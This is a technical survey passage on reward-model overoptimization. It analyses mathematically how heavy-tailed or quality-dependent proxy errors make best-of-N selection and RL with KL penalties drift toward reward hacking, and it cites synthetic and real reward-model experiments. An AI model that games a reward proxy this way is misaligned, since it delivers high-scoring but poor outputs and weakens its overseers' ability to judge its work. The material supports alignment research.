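Some reward models output a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. When the training data are numerical ratings r, a common loss is ln s + (r − μ)²/(2s²), which comes from assuming that the ratings are Gaussian. For pairwise comparisons, the matching formula for the probability that response A is preferred to B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)), which is Thurstone's model with unequal variances. Developers can instead train an ensemble of reward models and use the mean and standard deviation of their scores as μ and s. With either method, they can optimize the cautious score μ − k·s, where k sets the size of the penalty.

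The penalty is meant to guard against error, but if s is a standard deviation learned from ratings, it reflects how much people disagree about a response. The reward model may predict little disagreement about a very unusual output and still be badly wrong about its quality.

Even if s is the correct standard deviation of the error, the right k depends on the tail of the error distribution. With k = 2, a Gaussian error exceeds the penalty 2.3 percent of the time. If only the variance is known, that probability could be as high as 20 percent. Optimization widens the difference because it favors candidates with unusually large errors. To keep the chance that any of 10,000 independent candidates exceeds its penalty at about 5 percent, k must be 4.4 for Gaussian errors. For errors from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, k must be about 35.

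Heavy tails can make an ensemble more useful if its members' errors are independent. Suppose one of five models wrongly scores a response 100 while the other four score it 0. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 45, so subtracting even one standard deviation (k = 1) lowers the cautious score to −25. When errors are heavy-tailed, a large error in the mean usually comes from a single member, so it is accompanied by large disagreement. If the errors are instead Gaussian with equal variance, the ensemble's mean and standard deviation are statistically independent, and disagreement gives no information about whether the mean is too high.

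If all five models make the same mistake, s stays small and the penalty does not correct it, however heavy the tail is. Gao and colleagues give substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not carry over to human preferences. For ensembles, the assumption that members are independent therefore matters more than the assumption of a Gaussian shape.

### Convenient and essential assumptions

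A Gaussian assumption matters if replacing it with a heavier-tailed distribution changes the conclusion. The KL and win-rate limits for best-of-N still hold after this change, as does the proof that bounded true reward has at most one turning point. The Bradley–Terry formula is also largely a convenience for best-of-N, which ignores the spacing of scores, but it matters more for RL. Standardizing rewards within a training batch uses their mean and variance but doesn't require the rewards to be Gaussian.

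Whether a small KL divergence limits the gain in proxy score depends on the tail of the scores, as does whether a Gaussian fit predicts the results of further sampling. Developers can check this tail within the range of their samples. Whether a higher proxy score always means higher average utility, and whether a modest k is cautious enough, depends instead on the tail of the errors. That tail is harder to check, because measuring the errors requires knowing the true utility of the highest-scoring outputs.

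## What an extreme score says about quality when error is independent

Suppose that an output has a very high proxy score, t. If U = V + X and the error is independent of utility, Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of each possible utility v:

P(V = v, given U = t) ∝ p_V(v) · p_X(t − v),

where p_V and p_X are the probability densities of utility and error under the base policy. The factor p_V(v) is larger when utility v is common, and p_X(t − v) is larger when the error needed to reach t is common. What an extreme score reveals about quality depends on how the second factor varies with v when t is large.

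### Gaussian utility and Gaussian error

Let V and X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variances σ_V² and σ_X². The product of the two densities is then proportional to exp(−v²/(2σ_V²) − (t − v)²/(2σ_X²)). Completing the square shows that this is another Gaussian in v. Its mean, t·σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²), is the fixed fraction of the score that appears in Gao and colleagues' model. Its variance, σ_V²σ_X²/(σ_V² + σ_X²), does not depend on t, so utility is no more uncertain at an extreme score than at an ordinary one. If both variances are 1, a score of 10 implies an expected utility of 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

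Utility keeps its share of an extreme score because a Gaussian tail gets steeper further out, which makes a mix of utility and error much more likely than a large error alone. A score of 10 has a relative probability of exp(−25) if utility and error are both 5, compared with exp(−50) if the error is 10 and the utility is 0.

Selecting on the proxy still yields less utility than selecting on utility directly. When utility and error have equal variance, the best of 10,000 outputs has an average utility of 2.7 if chosen by proxy score and 3.9 if chosen by utility. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa posted on an online forum in May 2023, starts from this case and calls such a proxy inefficient but not doomed. It then warns that a Gaussian toy model can be very misleading, because most real-world distributions have heavier tails.

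### Three outcomes when utility is bounded

Gui and colleagues work out what happens for other errors when utility has a maximum and a minimum. Their result depends on how steeply the log density of the error falls,

r(x) = −d/dx ln p_X(x).

Compare an output of utility v with one of utility 0 when both score t. The first needs an error of only t − v, which is more probable than an error of t by a factor of p_X(t − v)/p_X(t). If r changes little between t − v and t, this factor is about exp(r(t)·v). Each unit of utility therefore makes an output more probable by r(t) nats, and the limit of r determines the outcome:

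- **r grows without limit**, as for Gaussian errors, where r(x) = x/σ_X². Average utility approaches its maximum.
- **r approaches a positive constant c**, as for Laplace errors, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b), so that c = 1/b. Average utility approaches E[V·exp(cV)]/E[exp(cV)], which lies between the base policy's average and the maximum.
- **r approaches zero**, as for Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors. Average utility returns to E[V], the base policy's average.

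Whenever r has a limit, the errors are heavy-tailed exactly when that limit is zero.

In the simplest example, utility is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and errors have unit scale. The odds that an output scoring t has utility 1 are then p_X(t − 1)/p_X(t), where p_X is the error density. These odds are exp(t − 1/2) for Gaussian errors, e for Laplace errors when t is at least 1, and (1 + t²)/(1 + (t − 1)²) for Cauchy errors (Student-t with 1 degree of freedom).

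| Score | Chance of good quality, Gaussian error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.731 | 0.605 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.731 | 0.552 |
| 50 | almost exactly 1 | 0.731 | 0.510 |

Suppose a response's true quality is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and its score is that quality plus an independent standard Cauchy error. The chance that the quality is 1 peaks at 0.724, at a score of about 1.6. A score of 50 provides almost no evidence of quality, because the error of 50 needed if the quality is 0 is almost as common as the error of 49 needed if it is 1.

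The same score represents very different amounts of selection in the three columns. About one output in 60,000 scores above 5 with Gaussian errors, one in 160 with Laplace errors and one in 14 with Cauchy errors. The contrast is sharper for equally rare outputs. At the score that only one output in 1,000 exceeds, the chance of good quality is 0.967 with Gaussian errors, 0.731 with Laplace and 0.502 with Cauchy.

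How much utility is lost to a plateau depends on the size of the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang solve the case where utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential. Average utility stops rising once the score passes 1, the highest possible utility. By their formula, it stops at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, but at 0.58 if the average error is 1. Random selection would give 0.50.

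A few heavy-tailed errors are enough to change the outcome. Gui and colleagues prove that if any fixed fraction of errors comes from a power-law distribution and the rest are Gaussian or exponential, average utility still returns to the base policy's average. In the example above, suppose that 999 in 1,000 errors are Gaussian and the rest are Cauchy. The chance of good quality is 0.97 at a score of 4, almost the same as if every error were Gaussian. It falls to 0.92 at a score of 5 and 0.61 at a score of 6, because nearly all errors that large are Cauchy. A reward model that is accurate on almost all outputs can be uninformative about the ones that strong optimization selects.

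### Errors that never make a higher score worse

Average utility rose throughout the Gaussian column of the table but rose and then fell in the Cauchy column. Gui and colleagues identify exactly which error distributions ensure that average utility never falls as the score rises. When the score increases from t to t + d, the relative probability of utility v changes by a factor of p_X(t + d − v)/p_X(t − v). If ln p_X is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, this factor is at least as large for high v as for low v, so a higher score shifts probability towards higher utilities, whatever the distribution of V.

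Such errors are called log-concave and include Gaussian, Laplace and logistic errors. Gui and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every error density that is not log-concave, there is a two-valued utility whose average falls as the score rises.

Log-concavity is a stronger condition than a light tail. Suppose that utility is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a bug in the grader adds 3 points to one response in ten, whatever its quality. Apart from a little Gaussian noise, the possible scores are 0, 1, 3 and 4. The errors are as light-tailed as a Gaussian, yet a response that scores 3 is bad and one that scores 1 is good. Unlike with a heavy tail, the problem goes away at the top, since every response that scores 4 is good.

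### Unbounded utility

Kwa and colleagues allow utility V to have no maximum and model optimization as keeping every output whose score U is at least t. They prove one theorem for heavy-tailed errors and one for light-tailed errors. Both theorems assume that V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

In the heavy-tailed theorem, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to E[V] as t grows, which is catastrophic Goodhart. It needs two further conditions:

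- The errors are subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one large error is nearly always responsible. Subexponential tails are always heavy, and the exceptions among heavy tails are contrived.
- Utility has a lighter tail than error by more than a linear factor. Formally, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

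The proof compares the distribution of V among selected outputs with its original distribution. An output of utility v is selected with probability P(X > t − v), so its relative weight is P(X > t − v)/P(X > t). Kwa and colleagues choose a slowly growing boundary h, for example h = 4 at t = 25, and split the possible utilities into four regions:

1. **Below −h.** Such low utilities are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer still.
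2. **Between −h and h.** Nearly all the original probability lies here. A heavy tail is so flat that errors of t − h and t + h are almost equally common, so every weight is close to 1 and selection barely changes the distribution.
3. **Between h and t − h.** Reaching t from here takes a sizeable utility and a sizeable error together. With subexponential errors, this is much less likely than one very large error.
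4. **Above t − h.** Utility alone nearly reaches the threshold, but it does so far less often than error does.

The second condition must overcome a factor of t because outputs in the fourth region have a utility of around t. Even if they make up a small share of the selected outputs, they add about t times that share to the average.

The light-tailed theorem applies when P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero as t rises, so the tail of the error eventually falls faster than any exponential. Average utility among the selected outputs then grows without limit, provided that V has no upper bound. For any level c, the proof compares outputs with utility below c to those with utility above c + 1. The higher-utility outputs need an error at least 1 point smaller to be selected, so the ratio of their chance of selection to that of the lower-utility outputs grows without limit as t rises. Eventually,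 almost no selected output has a utility below c.

Exponential errors meet the conditions of neither theorem, since P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) stays constant as t grows. If utility is a standard Gaussian and errors are Laplace with scale 1, the average utility of selected outputs levels off at 1 as selection gets stricter, although utility has no maximum. A light-tailed error is therefore not quite enough for unlimited gains under this model of optimization.

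When error is independent of utility, selecting outputs that score above a threshold t is never worse on average than the base policy. For any given error x, keeping outputs with utility V of at least t − x cannot lower their average utility, and this remains true after averaging over x. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it does harm.

### Earlier versions of the result

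Statisticians studied the same calculation in the 1970s, with an unknown quantity in place of utility and a measurement in place of the proxy score. A. P. Dawid's *Posterior expectations for large observations* (1973) gave general conditions under which a single extreme measurement leaves the estimate unchanged. Anthony O'Hagan's *On outlier rejection phenomena in Bayes inference* (1979) dealt with samples that contain an outlier. The outlier always pulls the estimate towards itself when errors are Gaussian, but has no effect when errors are Student-t and it is far enough from the other data.

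Heavy-tailed models appealed to statisticians partly because a gross recording error could not ruin an estimate. But an optimizer searches for outliers, so when error is heavy-tailed, it ends up with the outputs whose scores carry the least information about quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between U and V among the highest-scoring outputs. They call the Goodhart effect weak when this correlation vanishes and strong when it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. The correlation becomes negative when errors follow a power law and utility is bounded. When a power-law error exceeds a high level, the average excess is proportional to that level. Low-quality outputs need larger errors to pass the score threshold, so on average they exceed it by more and end up with the highest scores.

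Among the highest-scoring outputs, the correlation between score and utility can be misleading about the level of utility. When utility and error are both Gaussian, this correlation tends to zero as selection gets stricter, because the selected scores bunch together while the uncertainty about utility stays the same. If the error has a tenth of the utility's variance, the correlation is 0.95 over all outputs but only 0.59 among the top one in 10,000. Average utility still keeps rising. With power-law errors, the correlation also goes to zero eventually, but by then average utility has fallen back to the base policy's level.

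El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no proof for log-normal errors. Their numerical calculations suggested that utility rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they cautioned that the numbers might be unreliable. Gui and colleagues' theorem covers this case and implies that any second rise cannot last, because bounded utility eventually returns to its average when errors are log-normal.

### What best-of-N inherits

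Best-of-N uses only the ranking of scores, so the results above need translating from scores to ranks. Let Q(u) be the average utility of outputs at rank u, meaning those that outscore a fraction u of the base policy's outputs. Since the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), the average utility under best-of-N is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, this approaches the value of Q at the top of the ranking. As with an extreme score, that limit is the maximum for Gaussian errors, a plateau for Laplace errors and the base policy's average for power-law errors. The floor also applies here, because drawing a winner's rank is the same as choosing a threshold at random and then picking an output above it.

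The gain from one more draw, when there are already N, is

∫₀¹ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u).

Here u^N is the probability that all N existing draws rank below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one ranks above it. The product is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of the hundredth draw depends mainly on whether Q is still rising around the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that average utility under best-of-N never has more turning points than Q.

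Average utility can have more than one turning point as N grows. In the example of the grader with a bug, it rises from 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.80 at N = 4, falls to 0.74 at N = 13, and then rises towards 1. The result in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that bounded utility has at most one turning point therefore needs a further condition, such as Q having only one turning point.

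The speed of approach differs greatly between the three outcomes. With an exponential tail, the remaining distance to the plateau shrinks at least geometrically with N, so further draws soon become pointless. With Gaussian errors and utility spread evenly up to its maximum, the distance to the maximum shrinks as σ_X/√(2 ln N). Halving that distance requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. With Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the advantage over the base policy eventually shrinks as N^(−1/ν).

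Gui and colleagues also give an approximate best N for Student-t errors that are large compared with the range of utility. It is 1/P(T > √ν), where T is a standard Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom. This gives 4, 11 and 26 for 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. Exact calculations for a utility of 0 or 1 gave 5, 11 and 22 to 24. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed the best N, but it lowered the expected utility at that N.

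### Synthetic tests

Gui and colleagues' simulations match these predictions. They compared nine types of error at N up to 512, using six correlations between proxy and utility, from 0.5 to 0.95, and 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination. One of the nine types, a multiplicative error, violates independence. With evenly spread utility, 24 of the 54 combinations had a statistically clear downturn, and all 24 had Student-t errors.

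A higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, average utility peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. The drop from the peak to N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of utility. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, average utility peaked at N = 128 and the drop was 0.02.

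The factor N^(−1/ν) explains why errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced no downturn in the tested range. At N = 512 it is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom, but 0.81 for 30. With 30 degrees of freedom, the rule for the best N would put the peak at around N = 300,000, and at N = 512 the winner still comes from the part of the distribution that closely resembles a Gaussian. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that no best-of-N curve measured up to some N, however smoothly it rises, can rule out a later return to the average.

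Kwa and colleagues tested much larger values of N, up to 65,536, with 100 trials at each. Utility was unbounded, and its standard deviation was twice that of the error, except with Lévy errors, whose variance is infinite. With Gaussian errors, utility rose throughout. With log-normal errors and Student-t errors with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, utility peaked and then declined, usually starting at an N between about 100 and 1,000. The latest peak, near the end of the range, occurred when the errors had 5 degrees of freedom and utility had 10. With Lévy errors, utility never rose significantly above the base policy's level.

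These experiments confirm that the limits matter at practical N if errors are independent and have the assumed shape, but they are not evidence about the errors of real reward models.

### If true utility is heavy-tailed too

Utility may not be bounded or light-tailed. A trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed, for instance, and the value of research ideas may be too. If utility is heavy-tailed, an output might get an extreme score because it is exceptionally good.

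Suppose that both tails are power laws, with P(V > t) proportional to t^(−a) and P(X > t) proportional to t^(−b), where a and b are above 1 so that both means are finite. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Since one of the two variables usually supplies nearly all of an extreme score, the odds that utility supplied it are proportional to t^(b−a). When utility is responsible, it is about as large as the score, which gives four cases:

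| Exponents | Share of extreme scores due to utility | Average utility of outputs scoring above t |
|---|---|---|
| a < b (utility heavier) | approaches 1 | grows in proportion to t |
| a = b | stays between 0 and 1 | grows in proportion to t |
| b < a < b + 1 (error slightly heavier) | approaches 0 | grows as t^(1−(a−b)) |
| a > b + 1 (error much heavier) | approaches 0 | returns to the base policy's average |

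The last row is the heavy-tailed theorem of Kwa and colleagues. Swapping V and X in it gives the best case, where utility has the heavier tail by more than a linear factor. The average error among selected outputs then returns to its ordinary value, and nearly all of the extra score is real quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that in this case the correlation between U and V among the top scores approaches 1. In the third row, most top-scoring outputs are mistakes, but the few good ones are so valuable that average utility still grows without limit.

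Even when error has a much heavier tail than utility, heavy-tailed utility can keep selection from becoming harmful until scores are more extreme. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, errors are small compared with utility, but the error density falls as x^(−3.5) and the utility density as v^(−7). Selection becomes harmful only at around the top one in 4 million outputs.

The objection is therefore mathematically sound, but whether it is reassuring depends on which tail is heavier in practice. In an online discussion of this case, Kwa replied that error probably has the heavier tail by default. Kwa argued that Goodhart's law is very common in the real world, that most metrics work only because people notice when they fail and revise them, and that reward hacking in RL often produces very high scores. Kwa allowed that errors might be smaller than utility if the reward model were as capable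 as the policy and continually updated. These are informal judgements, and the tail of true utility is hard to measure. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that the safe course is to make the evaluator's errors light-tailed, since this works however heavy utility's tail is.

The assumption that error is independent of utility is harder to defend than any particular assumption about tails. If the proxy score has a ceiling but true utility does not, then X = U − V must become very negative for the best outputs, so error and utility cannot be independent. A reviewer of the forum post argued that an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well, but that a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation would break the usual link between rating and quality, and its error would not behave like random noise. Kwa also expects that error will not be independent of utility in practice,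 so that the outcome depends mainly on how good or bad the outputs with extremely large errors are.

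## When the size of the error depends on quality

When Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from open reward models, most of the distributions looked light-tailed. If the errors are also light-tailed and independent of utility, their theorem implies that stronger optimization should keep raising utility. But Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward fell under strong optimization.

Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and utility explains the discrepancy. A policy may reach large errors by producing features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, so high-error outputs would tend to be poor. They allow that a stronger search might find a heavy tail that their sampling missed, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open models lack. The fall might also be temporary, since light-tailed errors that are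 not log-concave can cause a dip even when they are independent of utility.

Light-tailed scores are also weaker evidence that the errors are light-tailed when error and utility are not independent. Suppose a few disastrous responses have a utility of −1,000 but receive ordinary scores. Their errors are close to +1,000, yet the score distribution looks normal. Kwa and colleagues note that heavy-tailed utility and error can cancel in this way, though they do not expect it in practice.

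### Unbiased errors that favour mediocre outputs

Errors that are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality can still allow overoptimization. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility V is a standard Gaussian. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Otherwise the error is zero, so the proxy is perfect for the best and worst outputs.

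An excellent output can score at least 4 only if its utility is at least 4, which happens about once in 30,000 draws. A mediocre output can reach that score with an error of between 3 and 5, which is far more common. About 1.8 percent of all outputs score above 4, and nearly all of them are mediocre.

| Score | Average utility at that score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
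| 10 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.91 |

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average utility as 0, but it is 1. The error has a constant size within the mediocre band, so outputs with extreme scores still tend to be near the top of the band. Average utility approaches 1 very slowly as the score rises, and only about one output in two million scores above 10. Their point still holds, because independent Gaussian errors would let average utility grow without limit. Here, even the most extreme scores indicate a utility of at most about 1, which one in six outputs from the base policy exceeds.

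### The noisiest quality level wins

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for bounded utility. Let the error at utility v be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v). Apart from a constant, the log density of a score t at utility v is

−t²/(2σ(v)²) + t·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

If σ is the same for every output, so is the first term, and the second term increases with utility. This is why independent Gaussian errors are harmless in the limit. If σ varies, the first term dominates at extreme scores because t² eventually outgrows t. That term is least negative where σ(v) is largest, so as t grows, nearly all the probability moves to the quality level with the largest error variance, whether that level is good or bad.

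Gui and colleagues prove that average utility under best-of-N approaches the utility where σ is largest as N grows, provided that σ is continuous and has a single maximum, at a utility that outputs can have. In the example of Kwa and colleagues, all utilities from −1 to 1 tie for the largest variance, and the second term breaks the tie in favour of 1. If the variance instead peaked at V = 0 and fell smoothly to zero on both sides, the limit would be 0.

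Selection on a proxy with independent error can never do worse on average than the base policy, but it can if the error depends on quality. If the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, best-of-N converges to the worst outputs as N grows. This can happen when the error multiplies utility, so that the score is U = V·(1 + ε), where V is utility and ε is Gaussian. Suppose utility ranges from −2 to 1. An output with utility 1 scores 10 only if ε = 9, but one with utility −2 scores 10 if ε = −6, which is much more likely. The highest scores then come from the worst outputs, because a large negative ε turns their negative utility into a positive score.

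Gui and colleagues repeated their synthetic test with uniformly distributed utility, but made the size of the Gaussian error rise or fall exponentially with utility. When the best outputs had the noisiest scores, average utility was highest at N = 512, the largest N tested, at all six correlations between proxy and utility. When the worst outputs had the noisiest scores, average utility peaked at a smaller N and then showed a statistically clear decline at four of the six correlations. The largest drop from the peak was 1.94 standard deviations of utility. Since no output is more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, this drop left best-of-N worse than choosing at random. One of the proxies that led to a decline still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83 percent of the time.

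In research on organizations, Denrell and Liu had already argued in 2012 that the highest performers need not be the most skilled, since an extreme result can indicate that luck had an unusually large influence. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017), which cites that paper, simulates the survival of 50 firms whose performance is skill plus luck, and replaces the worst tenth in every period. If each firm keeps the luck it started with, and luck has a Cauchy distribution, the share of skilled firms rises from one half and then falls most of the way back. If firms draw new luck in every period, the share keeps rising. Luck in this model is independent of skill, so the failure comes from the heavy tail. Persistence matters for reward models too, because scoring a response again does not help if the reward model repeats the same error.

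### A contest between correct and incorrect answers

For problems with checkable answers, utility has only two levels. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* analyses this contest. Let correct answers have Gaussian scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and incorrect answers μw and σw. The means determine whether a second draw helps, and the standard deviations determine what happens in the limit, which gives four cases:

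| Higher mean score | Larger standard deviation | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls towards 0 |

Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when μc > μw and σw > σc. This can happen even when the errors are unbiased, because the mean scores may equal the true utilities.

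Even in the first case, accuracy improves slowly. If a perfect judge picked the winner and one answer in ten were correct, every seven extra draws would halve the failure rate. With Gaussian scores, the failure rate after N draws shrinks roughly as N^(−((σc/σw)² − 1)). If σc is 20 percent larger than σw and the means are equal, halving the failure rate takes about five times as many draws.

The same comparison applies to other distributions. If correct answers have a heavier tail than incorrect ones, best-of-N keeps improving even though the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues rank the influences on an extreme score, with tail heaviness first, then spread, then quality.

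### Predicting the crossover

Since the highest of n Gaussian scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, the best correct and best incorrect answers draw level when

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)).

The difference between the standard deviations appears squared in the denominator of an exponent, so small changes in it change n* enormously. If the mean gap is 1 and σc = 1, then n* is about 260 for σw = 1.3, a crossover that a developer could easily sample past. For σw = 1.1, n* is about 5 × 10²¹, which is more samples than anyone will ever draw.

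n* is therefore hard to estimate from data. Suppose a developer has the scores of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to one prompt, and the true standard deviations are 1 and 1.3. The estimated difference of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.12. Even if the developer knows the mean gap exactly, changing the difference by one standard error moves n* to about 18 in one direction and about 2.6 million in the other. Estimating n* to within a factor of two, at one standard error, would take nearly 4,000 labelled answers of each kind. The calculation also assumes that both distributions stay Gaussian far into the tail.

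The crossover is also not the best N. The paper describes n* as only a leading-order scale, although it reports good agreement with the observed optimum in its own synthetic tests. Exact calculations for the example with σw = 1.3, when half of all answers are correct, give a different picture:

- Accuracy peaks at about 71 percent near N = 15.
- At n* = 260, accuracy is still 64 percent.
- Accuracy returns to 50 percent only between N = 3,000 and N = 4,000.

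The formula mispredicts when accuracy returns to 50 percent, partly because √(2 ln n) overstates Gaussian maxima. At n = 260, the best correct answer usually still outscores the best incorrect one. Accuracy peaks much earlier than the return to 50 percent because extra draws start to hurt once a new top-scoring answer is, on average, less likely to be correct than the one it replaces. This happens long before incorrect answers win most of the time. An answer with a score of 2 is correct with probability 0.72, one with a score of 5 with probability 0.42, and one with a score of 8 with probability 0.005. With σw = 1.1, accuracy peaks at an N of about a million, far below 5 × 10²¹. The condition on means and standard deviations can identify a risk of decline, but n* is a poor guide to when the decline begins.

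### Scores from real reward models

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* tested the theory on real scores, using an existing dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems cover mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the responses, and the paper estimated accuracy at each N using 1,000 draws of N responses from the 10,000.

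The paper summarizes the scores for three combinations of benchmark and language model. Correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in all 18 comparisons, and incorrect answers had a larger variance in 16. Of the individual problems, 71 percent met both conditions for a rise followed by a fall.

This does not mean that accuracy falls in 71 percent of cases at any practical N. In the summary figures, n* is about 20 for one reward model on grade-school mathematics and above 10³⁰ for another on harder problems. For the four reward models with full results by budget, average accuracy kept rising up to N = 8,192, the largest budget in the table. On other data, with only 32 responses per prompt, Gui and colleagues found that the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average in 6 of 65 combinations of task and reward model.

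A larger variance also doesn't always mean a heavier upper tail. On the grade-school problems, incorrect answers' scores were skewed to the left for all six reward models, so some of their extra variance came from answers with very low scores, which are never selected. The scores weren't consistently Gaussian either. On one set of mathematics problems, a goodness-of-fit test accepted a Gaussian for incorrect answers' scores in 45 percent of cases with one reward model but only 5 percent with another. Distributions that allow skew generally fitted better.

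### Stopping without labels

A developer choosing among new answers does not know which are correct, so cannot calculate n* directly. The paper proposes a rule that uses only the scores:

1. Draw at least 32 responses.
2. Fit a mixture of two Gaussians to their scores, and treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers.
3. If the lower component has the larger standard deviation, calculate n* from the fitted values.
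4. Stop once the number of draws reaches n*. Otherwise draw another response and repeat, up to the planned budget.

The table gives accuracy in percent at a planned budget of 8,192 draws. "Declining cases" are those that the paper classes as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, with rule | Declining cases, no stopping | Declining cases, with rule | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
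| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

The rule saves computation and loses little accuracy, but it prevents only part of the decline. With the Skywork 8B model, accuracy in the declining cases was 15.7 percent at 32 draws, so the rule avoided about a third of the later loss. One likely reason is that n* is often much larger than the best N, so the rule stops too late. At intermediate budgets, the rule slightly reduced overall accuracy, from 37.9 to 37.5 percent at 1,024 draws with the same model.

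Some of the apparent benefit would also come from choosing a smaller budget. Interpolating the results for the Skywork 8B model suggests that ordinary best-of-N with the same total number of draws would reach about 39.2 percent, against 39.4 percent with the rule. The difference is larger for the Llama model, where the rule reached 35.0 percent and ordinary best-of-N would reach about 34.2 percent. The paper also compared its rule with five variants of an earlier stopping method. The rule and the variants performed about equally well at an average of 32 draws, but at 1,024 draws the rule reached 33.9 percent, while the variants that could use that many draws reached at most 32.2 percent.

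The rule depends on the higher-scoring component being the correct one. In 11 percent of cases, incorrect answers had the higher mean. Usually their scores also varied more, so the rule did not trigger and best-of-N continued to get worse. In 1.4 percent of cases, correct answers had the lower mean but the larger variance, and stopping early could prevent a later recovery. Requiring a mean gap of at least 1 point before stopping would cut these cases to 0.4 percent, but it would also cut the share of cases where stopping could help from 71 to 57 percent. A two-part mixture may also fit a skewed distribution well when nearly all the answers are incorrect, and its components then need not correspond to correctness.

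## Why a KL penalty fails to contain heavy-tailed error

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty to stop the policy drifting too far during training. Whether this penalty limits the average proxy score depends on the tail of the base policy's scores.

### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

The Donsker–Varadhan bound limits how far an average can rise for a given KL divergence. Let h be any function of the response for which E₀[exp(h)] is finite, where E₀ is the average under the base policy π₀. Multiply each response's base probability by exp(h), then divide by E₀[exp(h)] so that the probabilities sum to 1. Call the result π_h. For any policy π, the definition of KL divergence gives

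KL(π‖π_h) = KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[h] + ln E₀[exp(h)].

KL divergence is never negative, so

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E₀[exp(h)],

with equality when π is π_h. Mroueh sets h = λ(U − E₀[U]) for some λ > 0 and divides by λ:

E_π[U] − E₀[U] ≤ KL/λ + (1/λ)·ln E₀[exp(λ(U − E₀[U]))].

If the scores are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter σ², the last term is at most λσ²/2. The right-hand side then has a minimum of √(2σ²·KL), at λ = √(2·KL)/σ. Raising the average of a Gaussian score with σ = 1 by 15 points therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 15²/2 = 112.5 nats.

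The bound also shows how a fixed penalty works when tails are thin. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026), which assumes sub-Gaussian rewards, applies the bound to the penalized objective, E[U] − β·KL. At a divergence of k nats, the objective can exceed its value for the base policy by at most √(2σ²k) − βk. This limit peaks at k = σ²/(2β²) and is negative beyond k = 2σ²/β². With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 2 nats, and any policy more than 8 nats from the base policy does worse on the objective than the base policy.

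For a heavy-tailed score, E₀[exp(λU)] is infinite for every λ > 0, so the bound places no limit on the gain. This alone does not prove that the gain is unlimited, since another argument might give a finite limit.

### The optimum needs a finite exponential moment

Setting h = U/β in the bound gives

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) ≤ β·ln E₀[exp(U/β)].

Equality holds for the base policy reweighted by exp(U/β), which is therefore the best policy under the penalty. This policy exists only if the exponential moment E₀[exp(U/β)] is finite. The moment is finite at every β for Gaussian scores, but only at β above 1 for exponential scores with mean 1. For heavy-tailed scores, it is infinite at every β, so a stronger penalty does not help.

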